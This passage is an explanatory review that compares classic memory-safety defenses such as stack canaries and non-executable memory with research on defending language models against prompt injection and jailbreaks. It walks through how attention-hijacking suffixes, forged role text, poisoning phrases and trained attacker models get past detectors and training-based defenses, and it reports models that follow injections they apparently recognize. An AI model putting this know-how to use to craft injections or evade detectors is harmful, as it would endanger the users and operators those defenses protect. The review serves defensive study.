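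The probes also leave open whether the model still has a record of the true tag. A reasoning tag may both leave a record of itself in the internal state and create an expectation of reasoning-like text. A probe trained on tags would then use both signals. Reasoning-style text inside user tags could produce the expectation without the record, and the probe would still classify the text as reasoning. The record of the true tag might survive elsewhere in the state, in which case the model has the information it needs to resist the attack but doesn't use it. A score of 85 percent is the output of a classifier fitted to web text and doesn't measure the model's confidence about who is speaking.

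The probe results come from four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 agent attempts used only gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues also attacked closed models, up to GPT-5, but could observe only their behavior. None of these models is among the strongest available today.

### Attention drawn away from earlier text

Text can also weaken a model's defenses without imitating another source. Some attacks do this by drawing attention weight away from earlier tokens just before the answer begins.

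Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied gibberish-looking suffixes that an optimization program generated to make models comply with harmful requests. The suffix sits between the request and a few template tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's. When the researchers blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, almost every successful attack failed. Blocking other routes out of the suffix only occasionally stopped an attack. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, the failed attack usually succeeded.

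They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. The attention output there, Y, is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token and the token itself. If Y_part is the sum for one part of the prompt, then

dominance of the part = (Y_part · Y) / (Y · Y)

and the dominances of all the parts add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), Y is (4, 0), and their dominances are 0.75 and 0.25. In the upper half of the layers, the optimized suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the contribution of the harmful request itself shrank sharply. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant.

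Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defense that cuts the strongest 1 percent of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. It doesn't require knowing which part of the text is the suffix. Attack success fell from 60 percent to 9 percent on Gemma2-2B, 16 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two standard tests of usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points. All three models are small, and the suffixes all came from one method.

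In a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, an altered picture can draw attention in the same way. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) report in *Seeing No Evil* that an attack on LLaVA-1.5 reduced the share of attention going to the opening of the prompt from 34 to 6 percent. To test whether this loss causes the harmful answers, they kept the altered image but added a constant b to the attention scores of the system-prompt tokens in another model, Qwen-VL. Because of the softmax, adding b multiplies a token's weight by e^b relative to tokens without the addition. With b = 2 the factor is about 7.4, enough to raise a share of 6 percent to 32 percent. At that setting, attack success over 50 prompts fell from 88 to 26 percent.

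Since the image stayed the same, the experiment supports a causal role for attention, but it has weaknesses. Smaller boosts did little, with settings of 0.5 and 1 leaving success at 76 and 84 percent. The strongest boost also shortened the model's answers, which may by itself have reduced the amount of harmful text. Li and colleagues don't report boosting unrelated tokens by the same amount for comparison. And Qwen-VL relies mainly on role markers and formatting at the start of its prompt, not on written safety rules, so the test doesn't show that such rules had stopped affecting the model's output.

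### A forged label

As in the recall tests, later text does not change the keys and values stored for earlier text, because each token in these transformers can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Some of the model's recognition of harm can also survive a successful attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examined Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose attention layers each contain several heads that compute attention in parallel. Successful jailbreaks suppressed certain heads in early layers, but other heads in the middle layers still responded strongly to the harmful request. Intervening on just eight of the early heads raised compliance with normally refused requests from zero to over 95 percent. Such an intervention is therefore enough to produce a jailbreak, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

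The attack on the login program's name field changed the isAdmin flag, whereas role confusion leaves the tag correct. It is more like a web server that records each user's privileges accurately but grants access based on a "role" field in the incoming request, where anyone can write "administrator". No memory changes improperly, so a bounds check would not catch the attack. Diverted attention requires no forgery and is closer to a program that still stores its access rules but no longer checks them.

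A programmer can fix the web server by making it ignore the field and look up the record. A language model has no separate step for looking up a tag, because the same layers process tags, style and position together. Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Ye and colleagues' description of role tags as a formatting trick that became a security architecture. However, the software around the model still tracks where every stretch of text came from, so a defender with access to the model's internal state can compare the true source with the role that a probe reads from that state.

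## Stack canaries and detectors that read a model's internal state

A canary lets a program detect an overwrite before it uses the overwritten value. Several teams have built detectors meant to do something similar for language models. These detectors read a model's internal state while it processes a prompt, usually before it writes anything, and raise an alarm if the state resembles states produced by attacks.

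### A secret word beside the return address

Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998), in *StackGuard*, added canaries to C programs by changing fewer than 100 lines of the compiler gcc. When a function starts, the program puts an extra value, the canary, between the function's local variables and the return address:

input buffer → other variables → canary → return address

An overflow writes bytes one after another in the direction of the arrows, so it has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. Just before the function returns, the program compares the canary with a stored copy. If the two match, it jumps to the return address. Otherwise it halts.

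The canary check requires no judgment about what the bytes mean. No correct C program writes to the canary, so a changed canary means that some write went out of bounds. False alarms are therefore very rare. The cause may be an ordinary bug rather than an attack, but either way the program's memory is damaged. Halting is the only safe response, because the overflow may already have corrupted an unknown amount of other data.

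An attacker can get past a canary in two ways. One is to write to the return address without touching the canary. A stray pointer can do this, and so can a careless copy into an array of records with gaps between them, if the canary falls in a gap. The other is to learn the canary's value and include it in the overflow at the right place. StackGuard makes guessing hard by choosing new random canaries each time a program starts. A guess at a random 32-bit value succeeds about once in 4 billion attempts, and each wrong guess halts the program. But an attacker who can read the running program's memory, for example through a second flaw, doesn't have to guess.

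Cowan and colleagues attacked eight vulnerable programs with real exploits. All eight attacks worked without StackGuard and failed with it, including two that were published only after StackGuard was written. However, the attacks on SuperProbe and Perl didn't target a return address. They failed only because the canaries had shifted other data in memory, and adjusted versions succeeded. The protection made the gcc compiler itself run 7 percent slower and slowed a program that indexes source code by 42 to 80 percent.

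Tim Newsham (1997) had already objected on the Bugtraq security mailing list that StackGuard left local variables, global data and the heap unprotected. Cowan (1997) agreed and quoted Steve Bellovin's recollection of an early Unix login program that was open to the name-field attack because it kept its "logged in" flag next to an input buffer.

Cowan and colleagues called their approach "destination oriented" because it guards what the attacker wants to change rather than fixing every flaw that allows a change. They conjectured that a program has fewer critical values than exposed interfaces. The defender has to know where those values are. A model's hidden state has no fixed layout, so it has no obvious place for a canary. Detectors for models look for statistical signs of an attack instead.

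### Activation spikes in a Mamba model

*CLASP*, the detector for hidden state poisoning, relies on one such sign. When a Mamba model processes a poisoning phrase, the norms of the vectors that its blocks produce rise sharply at the phrase's tokens. The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The norm doesn't measure a vector's direction, so CLASP also uses other measurements, such as percentiles and 13 individual entries that respond unusually often to poisoning phrases. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns the 200 most useful measurements into a score for each token.

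The researchers made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés. One was clean, one contained one or two poisoning phrases, and one contained harmless phrases in the same positions. They used 15 poisoning triggers and 15 harmless phrases of similar form. The harmless versions keep the classifier from succeeding just by detecting inserted text.

A document counts as flagged if at least one of its tokens scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

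F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect recall and 10 percent precision has an F1 of 18 percent.

| Triggers in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known from training | 99.2 percent | 99.4 percent | 99.3 percent |
| One trigger new, average of 15 tests | 97.7 percent | 96.3 percent | 96.9 percent |
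| First group of five similar triggers new | 95.2 percent | 93.5 percent | 94.3 percent |
| Second group new | 97.9 percent | 98.7 percent | 98.3 percent |
| Third group new | 81.8 percent | 82.6 percent | 82.2 percent |

The last three rows average 91.6 percent, the figure the researchers give for structurally new triggers. The groups in that average differ widely, and a defender can't know in advance which group a future attack will resemble. For each test, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best F1. A working detector needs one threshold, fixed before the attack arrives, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

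They argue that the classifier can't memorize the triggers because it sees measurements from only one token at a time. But a Mamba model's activations at one token also depend on the tokens before it, so this restriction doesn't rule out memorization. The tests with new triggers are better evidence that the classifier has learned something more general.

The researchers did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker, who would know about it and design triggers to avoid it. They acknowledge this and note that an attacker could use the detector's scores to refine a trigger. They also tested it only on résumés. The detector's most serious errors involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words such as "System". These may be more common in some applicants' writing than in others', so the researchers recommend that a person review every flagged résumé.

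Also unlike a canary, CLASP runs its own Mamba model over each document before the protected model reads it. An alarm therefore reflects the text's effect on that Mamba model, and the protected model may be unharmed, as the hybrids mostly were in the recall tests.

### Successful and failed attacks

An experimenter can test whether a detector responds to harm or only to the presence of an attack by scoring it separately on successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey did this in 2026 for five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Both work for Operant AI, a security vendor, but other teams developed all five detection methods.

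Two of the methods look for signs of an injection. *PIShield* (2025) trains a detector to separate prompts that contain an injection from clean ones, using the vector at the prompt's last token in one layer. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on the output of J-lens, an interpretability method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal state into words the model may be about to use.

Attention Tracker measures how far the attention of certain heads has shifted away from the user's instruction by the end of the prompt. The fourth method adapts the role probes of Ye and colleagues and scores how strongly the external text reads as system text. The last method comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection, whether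 or not the agent obeys it.

Gupta and Tembey gave each model 2,000 prompts that contained an injection and had another language model judge whether the response followed it. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They compared each group of successful attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt.

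| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker is best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield is best at detecting failed ones. Combining the two groups would hide this difference. Across all Gemma attacks, PIShield scores 0.935 and Attention Tracker 0.707, largely because most of the attacks failed.

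Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognize and refuse a blatant injection, so a detector that checks for recognition scores highest on attacks that do no harm. But to follow an injection, the model has to draw on the untrusted text as it forms its answer, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that.

But successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions made by a single recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might partly be responding to the recipe. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, and each detector favors the same group of attacks as on Gemma, so the recipe is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The test covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and the researchers had to adapt some of the detectors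 to fit it.

### Damage or suspicious input

A high score from PIShield is useful evidence that the input looks suspicious, but unlike a changed canary, it isn't direct evidence of damage. The operator can't tell from the score whether the model is about to do something wrong.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured the difference directly. For each attention head, they calculated how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the untrusted data:

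ratio = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

If a head gives 30 percent of its attention to the instruction, 10 percent to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, the ratio is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If an injection reverses the first two figures, the ratio falls to 0.25.

They trained one probe on these ratios to detect injections, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. When they used the same score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC fell to 0.707. A second probe, trained on whether attacks had succeeded, reached 0.953. The first probe needed only about ten attention heads per task on Qwen3-8B, while the second typically used 100 to 300.

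This matters when a detector blocks documents. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts containing injections, with only a basic prompt to protect it, and resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A detector of injections would block all 322 of those texts, although the model would have handled them correctly. Using both probes, Qin and colleagues blocked 12.4 percent of those 322 texts and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6 percent of the 500. The second probe's output is still a prediction made before the model answers, and an attacker who can see its scores can get more attacks past it.

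Known-answer detection works more like a canary. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who picks a random secret key, tells a model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably diverted the model. The attacker can't forge the reply without knowing the key. An ordinary checking model raised false alarms on up to 10 percent of clean texts and missed up to 21 percent of optimized attacks. Liu and colleagues improved on this by training the checking model to be easier to hijack. The trained model raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7 percent of the existing attacks tested.

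Qin and colleagues tested the ordinary version on the same six models. It separated attacked from clean inputs well on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, with AUROCs of about 0.98. On all three Qwen3 models it scored 0.5, no better than chance, because they repeated the key with or without an injection. The researchers conclude that the method measures how easily a model is hijacked, which is what a canary should measure.

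However, in their sentiment test, 178 of the 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded without any warning from the key. An overflow has to cross the canary to reach the return address, but an injection can hijack one task without disturbing another, much like a write that skips the canary.

The security tools Vigil and Rebuff use the word "canary" for a different check. They put a secret word in the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in the model's output. This would reveal a prompt leak, not an overwrite. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that the default versions of both checks caught none of the leaks in its tests.

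### Recognizing an injection and acting anyway

A detector is only useful if something acts on its result. Dong and colleagues tested exposure probes on eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. On tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. The internal state therefore contains information about the injection before the model acts, but the models often don't use it, and attacks on some of them succeed almost half the time in the hardest settings.

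Gupta and Tembey then read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning at 634 points where the probe had detected an injection in a tool result. In 47.0 percent of cases, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the risk, but the model then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9 percent, the reasoning didn't discuss the risk at all.

Detection doesn't seem to be the missing step. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on the base versions of two models, before either had been trained to act as an assistant. Dong and colleagues conclude that models acquire this information in pretraining, and that later training doesn't reliably connect it to safe behavior. But a probe's success shows only that a classifier can extract the information. The model's later layers may not use it in the same form.

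The StackGuard compiler connects detection to response in every protected function, because the instruction that checks the canary also determines whether the program continues. Dong and colleagues added this connection through the software around the model. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.9 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

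Most of that protection comes from the warning. Inserting it at every turn, without using the probe, gave nearly the same attack success rates, 3.6 percent and zero. The probe mainly helped preserve the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 92.4 percent of tasks that contained no attack when it had no defense, 82.4 percent with a constant warning, and 89.7 percent when the probe decided when to warn.

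### A hundred false alarms for each true one

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 99 percent of poisoned documents but also flags 1 percent of clean ones. Among 10,000 documents, it will almost certainly flag the poisoned one, but it will also flag about 100 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

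If p is the share of poisoned documents, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

To reduce this to one false alarm per true alarm, the detector in the example would have to flag only about one clean document in 10,000.

Benchmarks make this problem hard to see because they contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. A third of CLASP's test documents were poisoned. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 0.4 percent of unpoisoned documents in the test with known triggers and about 9 percent in the hardest test. If one document in 10,000 were poisoned, those rates would produce about 40 false alarms per true alarm in the first case and about 1,100 in the second. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get either, because it summarizes performance over all thresholds and the operator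 has to use one.

Liu and colleagues warn that application operators may eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. StackGuard can halt a program because its alarms are almost always justified. Rejecting an applicant's résumé on a 1 percent chance of poisoning would be indefensible. Adding an unnecessary warning to the model's reasoning does much less harm, so a detector that only adds warnings can be worth running even with a fairly high false-alarm rate.

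### Shortcuts in the training data

All these calculations assume that a detector works as well in use as in testing. It may not if it has learned an incidental difference between the attacks and the clean examples in its training data.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe separated clean screenshots from ones with a banner of malicious instructions pasted on, with an AUROC of 0.998. When the researchers replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, font, color and position, the AUROC was again 0.998. The probe did no better than chance (0.489) at separating malicious banners from gibberish ones, so it had apparently learned to detect a banner with text on it.

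The probe was somewhat sensitive to a banner's content, and ranked malicious banners above those with harmless instructions of the kind an ordinary website might display, with an AUROC of 0.718. This figure is uncertain because the test set had only 20 attacked screenshots and five different harmless instructions.

The same study tested instructions hidden in a page's text or in a tool's output. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. The test can therefore be passed without reading the text. The probes would have scored higher if they had made full use of length, so this result doesn't show that they used it. Outside an experiment, a defender couldn't calculate the length difference because there would be no clean version to compare with.

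A detector can also learn to recognize which dataset an example came from. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, combined 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The overall score fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others. On three other models, the gap was as large as 16.5 points.

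Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset is enough to get the right answer, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6 percent of the time. To see how much the probes rely on this, Fomin broke the internal state down into features meant to correspond to single concepts. For each feature, he compared the weight a classifier gives it when trained on all the data with the weight after one dataset is removed:

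retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.1, so its weight depended mostly on that dataset. By this measure, 28 to 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts. Some of the drop in performance on a new dataset may instead come from new kinds of attack in that dataset.

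Dong and colleagues reply that shortcuts are mainly a problem of small training sets, and note that Li and colleagues used only 80 recorded agent runs. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, probes trained on few examples also did much better on the training data than in new settings, but the gap narrowed as they added examples. A probe trained on one benchmark reached 0.965 on two others, and probes trained on English worked on a Chinese translation.

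These results make it unlikely that the probes depend on the quirks of a single dataset, but more data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut that all the benchmarks share. In each benchmark, the attacked tool results contain an inserted instruction and the others don't, so a probe that detects any instruction in a tool result could score well. Dong and colleagues' analysis partly supports this explanation. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probe's scores best matched a description that says a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond and doesn't mention malice. When Gupta and Tembey adapted the method to their own prompts, its overall AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, well below the scores in the original study.

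*PIShield* acknowledges that its detector may raise false alarms when a document legitimately contains instructions. It argues that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often unclear, and that instructions in untrusted data are common enough in attacks to be worth detecting. That may be reasonable for product reviews, which rarely tell the reader to do anything, but an email assistant will find requests to confirm a meeting or send a file in a large share of legitimate messages.

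## Non-executable memory and the separation of instructions from data

Non-executable memory lets an attacker's bytes into the program but stops them from running as instructions, without having to recognize the attack. A detector only raises an alarm, and if it misses a poisoned document, the document can do everything it could have done without the detector.

### Pages the processor refuses to run

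Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the operating system sets permissions for each page. With non-executable memory, one permission determines whether the processor may run the page's contents, and the processor checks it whenever it fetches an instruction. A program can still read and write a page marked as data, but if it tries to run an instruction there, the processor blocks it and the operating system normally ends the program. The classic attack on the return address puts the attacker's instructions on the stack, which is marked as data, so jumping to them now only crashes the program.

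CERT.at points out that the PDP-11/45, a minicomputer of the 1970s, already had separate spaces for instructions and data. But page permissions on the Intel processors in ordinary PCs didn't cover execution, so a program could run code from any page it could read. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer published a Linux patch that made the stack non-executable by using an older Intel feature that limits where code can run. PaX, another Linux patch, extended the protection to other data pages in 2000. It had to emulate the missing permission in software, which slowed programs down.

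AMD added the permission to its processors in 2003 (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*). Microsoft began using it in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP and called the feature Data Execution Prevention. By default, the feature protected only Windows's own components, because some older programs ran code from data pages and would have crashed.

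### Attacks that bring no code

In August 1997, long before Windows had the defense, Solar Designer showed how to get around the Linux patch. The attack, called return-into-libc, replaces the return address with the address of a function in libc, the standard library that nearly every C program loads, and supplies the function's arguments. One libc function runs any command it receives as text, so a single call can be enough. The attack puts no instructions on the stack, and the processor runs only instructions from pages marked as code, so non-executable memory doesn't stop it.

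*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Hovav Shacham, 2007) showed that an attacker can perform any computation using code already in libc, even if a defender removes the dangerous functions. Return-into-libc attacks could only call whole functions. Shacham's method, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of existing code, each a few instructions long and ending in a return. A return instruction takes the next address from the stack, which the attacker has filled, so each fragment leads to the next. Many of these fragments were never written by a programmer, because Intel instructions vary in length and a processor that starts in the middle of one may read a different, valid instruction.

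In such an attack the stack holds only addresses and numbers. The processor treats them as data, yet they determine what the program does.

The hardware consistently kept data pages from running as code. This stopped attackers from running newly injected code, but it didn't achieve the defenders' broader goal of keeping attackers from choosing what runs, since they could still reuse code already in memory. Non-executable memory was still worth having because it ended the simplest attack and forced attackers to find out where useful code was in memory.

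### Training a model to rank its sources

The language-model counterparts of non-executable memory try to keep a model from treating outside text as instructions. Some rely on training alone, while others also change how the model represents or processes the text.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of instructions, in 2024. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked source from examples of conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits this work with formalizing the ranking.

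OpenAI is still developing instruction-hierarchy training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions while generating new attacks against it. Its average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. They warn that models can also learn shortcuts, such as refusing too often. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training in which the higher-priority instruction acts as a function and the lower-priority one as its input. If the system prompt says to reverse any text and the user writes "use capital letters", the right answer is the user's text reversed. A short Python program can compute that answer, so the training needs no human judge.

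With structured queries (StruQ), the software around the model puts instructions and data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. Training then teaches the model to follow only the instruction field. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires a modified interface and retraining, which is difficult for developers who can't change the model's weights.

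SecAlign keeps the separate fields but trains on pairs of answers to prompts that contain both a user's instruction and an injected one. Training makes the answer that follows the user's instruction more likely relative to the answer that follows the injected one.

SecAlign works well against fixed attacks. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.3-70B and found that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 23.1 to 2.1 percent. They then trained another language model by trial and error to write injections for a different benchmark, InjecAgent. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against SecAlign 5 percent of the time, while the strongest trained attacker succeeded 82 percent of the time. The trained attacker's success rate was 99 percent without a defense.

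SecAlign also changed how the model treats legitimate instructions. When one worked example came before a school mathematics problem, the model's accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for the original model. It often answered the example instead of the question. The training data had only one instruction to follow per prompt, and Shilov and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut from that format. More varied training data might fix this.

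### A second vector for every word

In all these methods, the word "send" enters the model as the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page, so the model has to infer the source from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each token one of two vectors, depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data.

The software that assembles the prompt first labels each stretch of text. In an email assistant, the user's request is an instruction and every email is data. The model then looks up each token's usual vector, its embedding. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged and rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. To do this, it takes the entries in pairs, swaps them and reverses one sign:

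(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, ...) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, ...)

For example, the rotation turns (3, 1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, −5, 2), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original vector. The rotation is fixed, so it adds nothing to learn. The sender of an email can't prevent it because the software assigns the label.

A model that has never seen rotated embeddings needs further training. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions on the same tasks, with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data.

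One test of how well a model separates instructions from data inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction in the first case but not in the second.

| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, ASIDE | Instructions carried out, standard | Instructions carried out, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
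| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 percent | 81.0 percent | 38.8 percent | 39.1 percent |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 percent | 80.9 percent | 60.3 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 percent | 64.1 percent | 71.7 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 percent | 71.4 percent | 58.9 percent | 66.3 percent |

The gain was largest on Mistral 7B, at 44.1 points, but that model also carried out far fewer instructions, 25.3 percent instead of 45.0. Some of its apparent separation may therefore come from a general tendency to follow fewer instructions. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle measure, since ASIDE changed all six models' scores by less than three points on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers.

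ASIDE also made prompt injection harder, but the effect varied by model. On one set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. It fell from 47.0 to 8.1 percent on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the rotation itself was responsible, the researchers removed it from only the injected tokens' vectors in a trained ASIDE model. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

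### Follow-ups in 2026

A processor can still read every byte on a page marked non-executable, but marking text as data can make a language model ignore it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes treating text as data from ignoring it. Suppose a model has to list the universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Tests that count only obeyed injections score the last two responses as equally good.

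| Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed the insertion | Handled it as text | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 49.1 percent | 50.2 percent | 7.7 percent |
| ASIDE | 5.7 percent | 39.6 percent | 24.7 percent |
| SecAlign | 0.7 percent | 67.0 percent | 26.1 percent |

A model can obey an insertion and also handle it as text, so the rows needn't add up to 100. But at least 30 percent of ASIDE's answers fit none of the columns because they were refusals, off-topic or wrong in some other way. ASIDE's short training may partly explain this.

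Further training can reduce this loss of content. Hermon and colleagues trained SecAlign further, rewarding it most for treating inserted instructions as text. On an editing task not used in this training, it then left out 16.8 percent of the insertions, down from 53.5 percent, and still obeyed fewer than 1 percent.

ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges without tools. Shilov and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that can use tools. The agent completed only 10 percent of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks, because it no longer produced usable tool calls. The team included three of ASIDE's developers and tried several ways of adapting the method.

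Their alternative, Heads of Security, leaves the embeddings alone and changes how much attention each head pays to untrusted tokens. Training gives every head a set of gates between 0 and 1. Each gate g multiplies a token's weight before the weights are scaled to add up to one:

weight of token j = g_j × exp(score of j) / sum of g × exp(score) over all tokens

If a user's request and an injected command have equal attention scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. A gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the command changes these weights to 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the document. For Llama-3.3-70B, this method uses 46,080 learned parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

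The strongest trained attacker succeeded 10 percent of the time against gpt-oss-20b with these gates, compared with 85 percent against SecAlign and 97 percent with no defense. An attacker with full access to the model could still reach a 50 percent success rate but needed about three times as much computation.

The gates also have drawbacks. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, they reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when it wasn't under attack from 33.7 to 18.3 percent. When gpt-oss-20b had to report suspicious emails, they reduced the share of injections it flagged from 11.0 to 3.1 percent. The method can't be applied directly to the recurrent layers of hybrid models, which assign no separate weight to each earlier token.

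### The objection that a model has only a next token

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that instructions and data can be completely separated in a language model. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison with older injection attacks is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can pass user input as a value that the engine will never run. A language model, David C writes, doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to favor instructions, or marking which text is data, is an attempt to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

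David C suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for a model, David C recommends limiting the damage with conventional software and avoiding uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Taken literally, the objection doesn't hold for ASIDE, which uses different vectors for the same word depending on whether it appears in an instruction or in data. Swapping these vectors changes how often the model follows instructions.

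But ASIDE's rotation signals the separation and doesn't enforce it, and training determines how far the model follows that signal. For a processor, reading a byte and running it are separate operations, so the hardware can allow reading and block execution. A transformer processes all its input through the same layers, so there is no point at which it could check a permission.

Zverev and colleagues' measurements show that a model can encode the difference between instructions and data without reliably acting on it. A classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens in an ASIDE model with 100 percent accuracy from the first layer, yet over a quarter of the attacks in one set succeeded. They also tested an earlier method that adds a learned vector to data tokens. The classifier was again 100 percent accurate at the first layer, but the models separated instructions from data no more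 consistently than the standard versions did.

These results also bear on an attempt to prove that the problem can't be solved. Pant and colleagues start from a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate when guessing whether a vector comes from a trusted source:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − D)

D is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same vectors equally often, and 1 if their vectors never overlap. In an ordinary model the vectors overlap, so some error is unavoidable. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defense working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. They treat ASIDE as an exception because its mark can't be forged.

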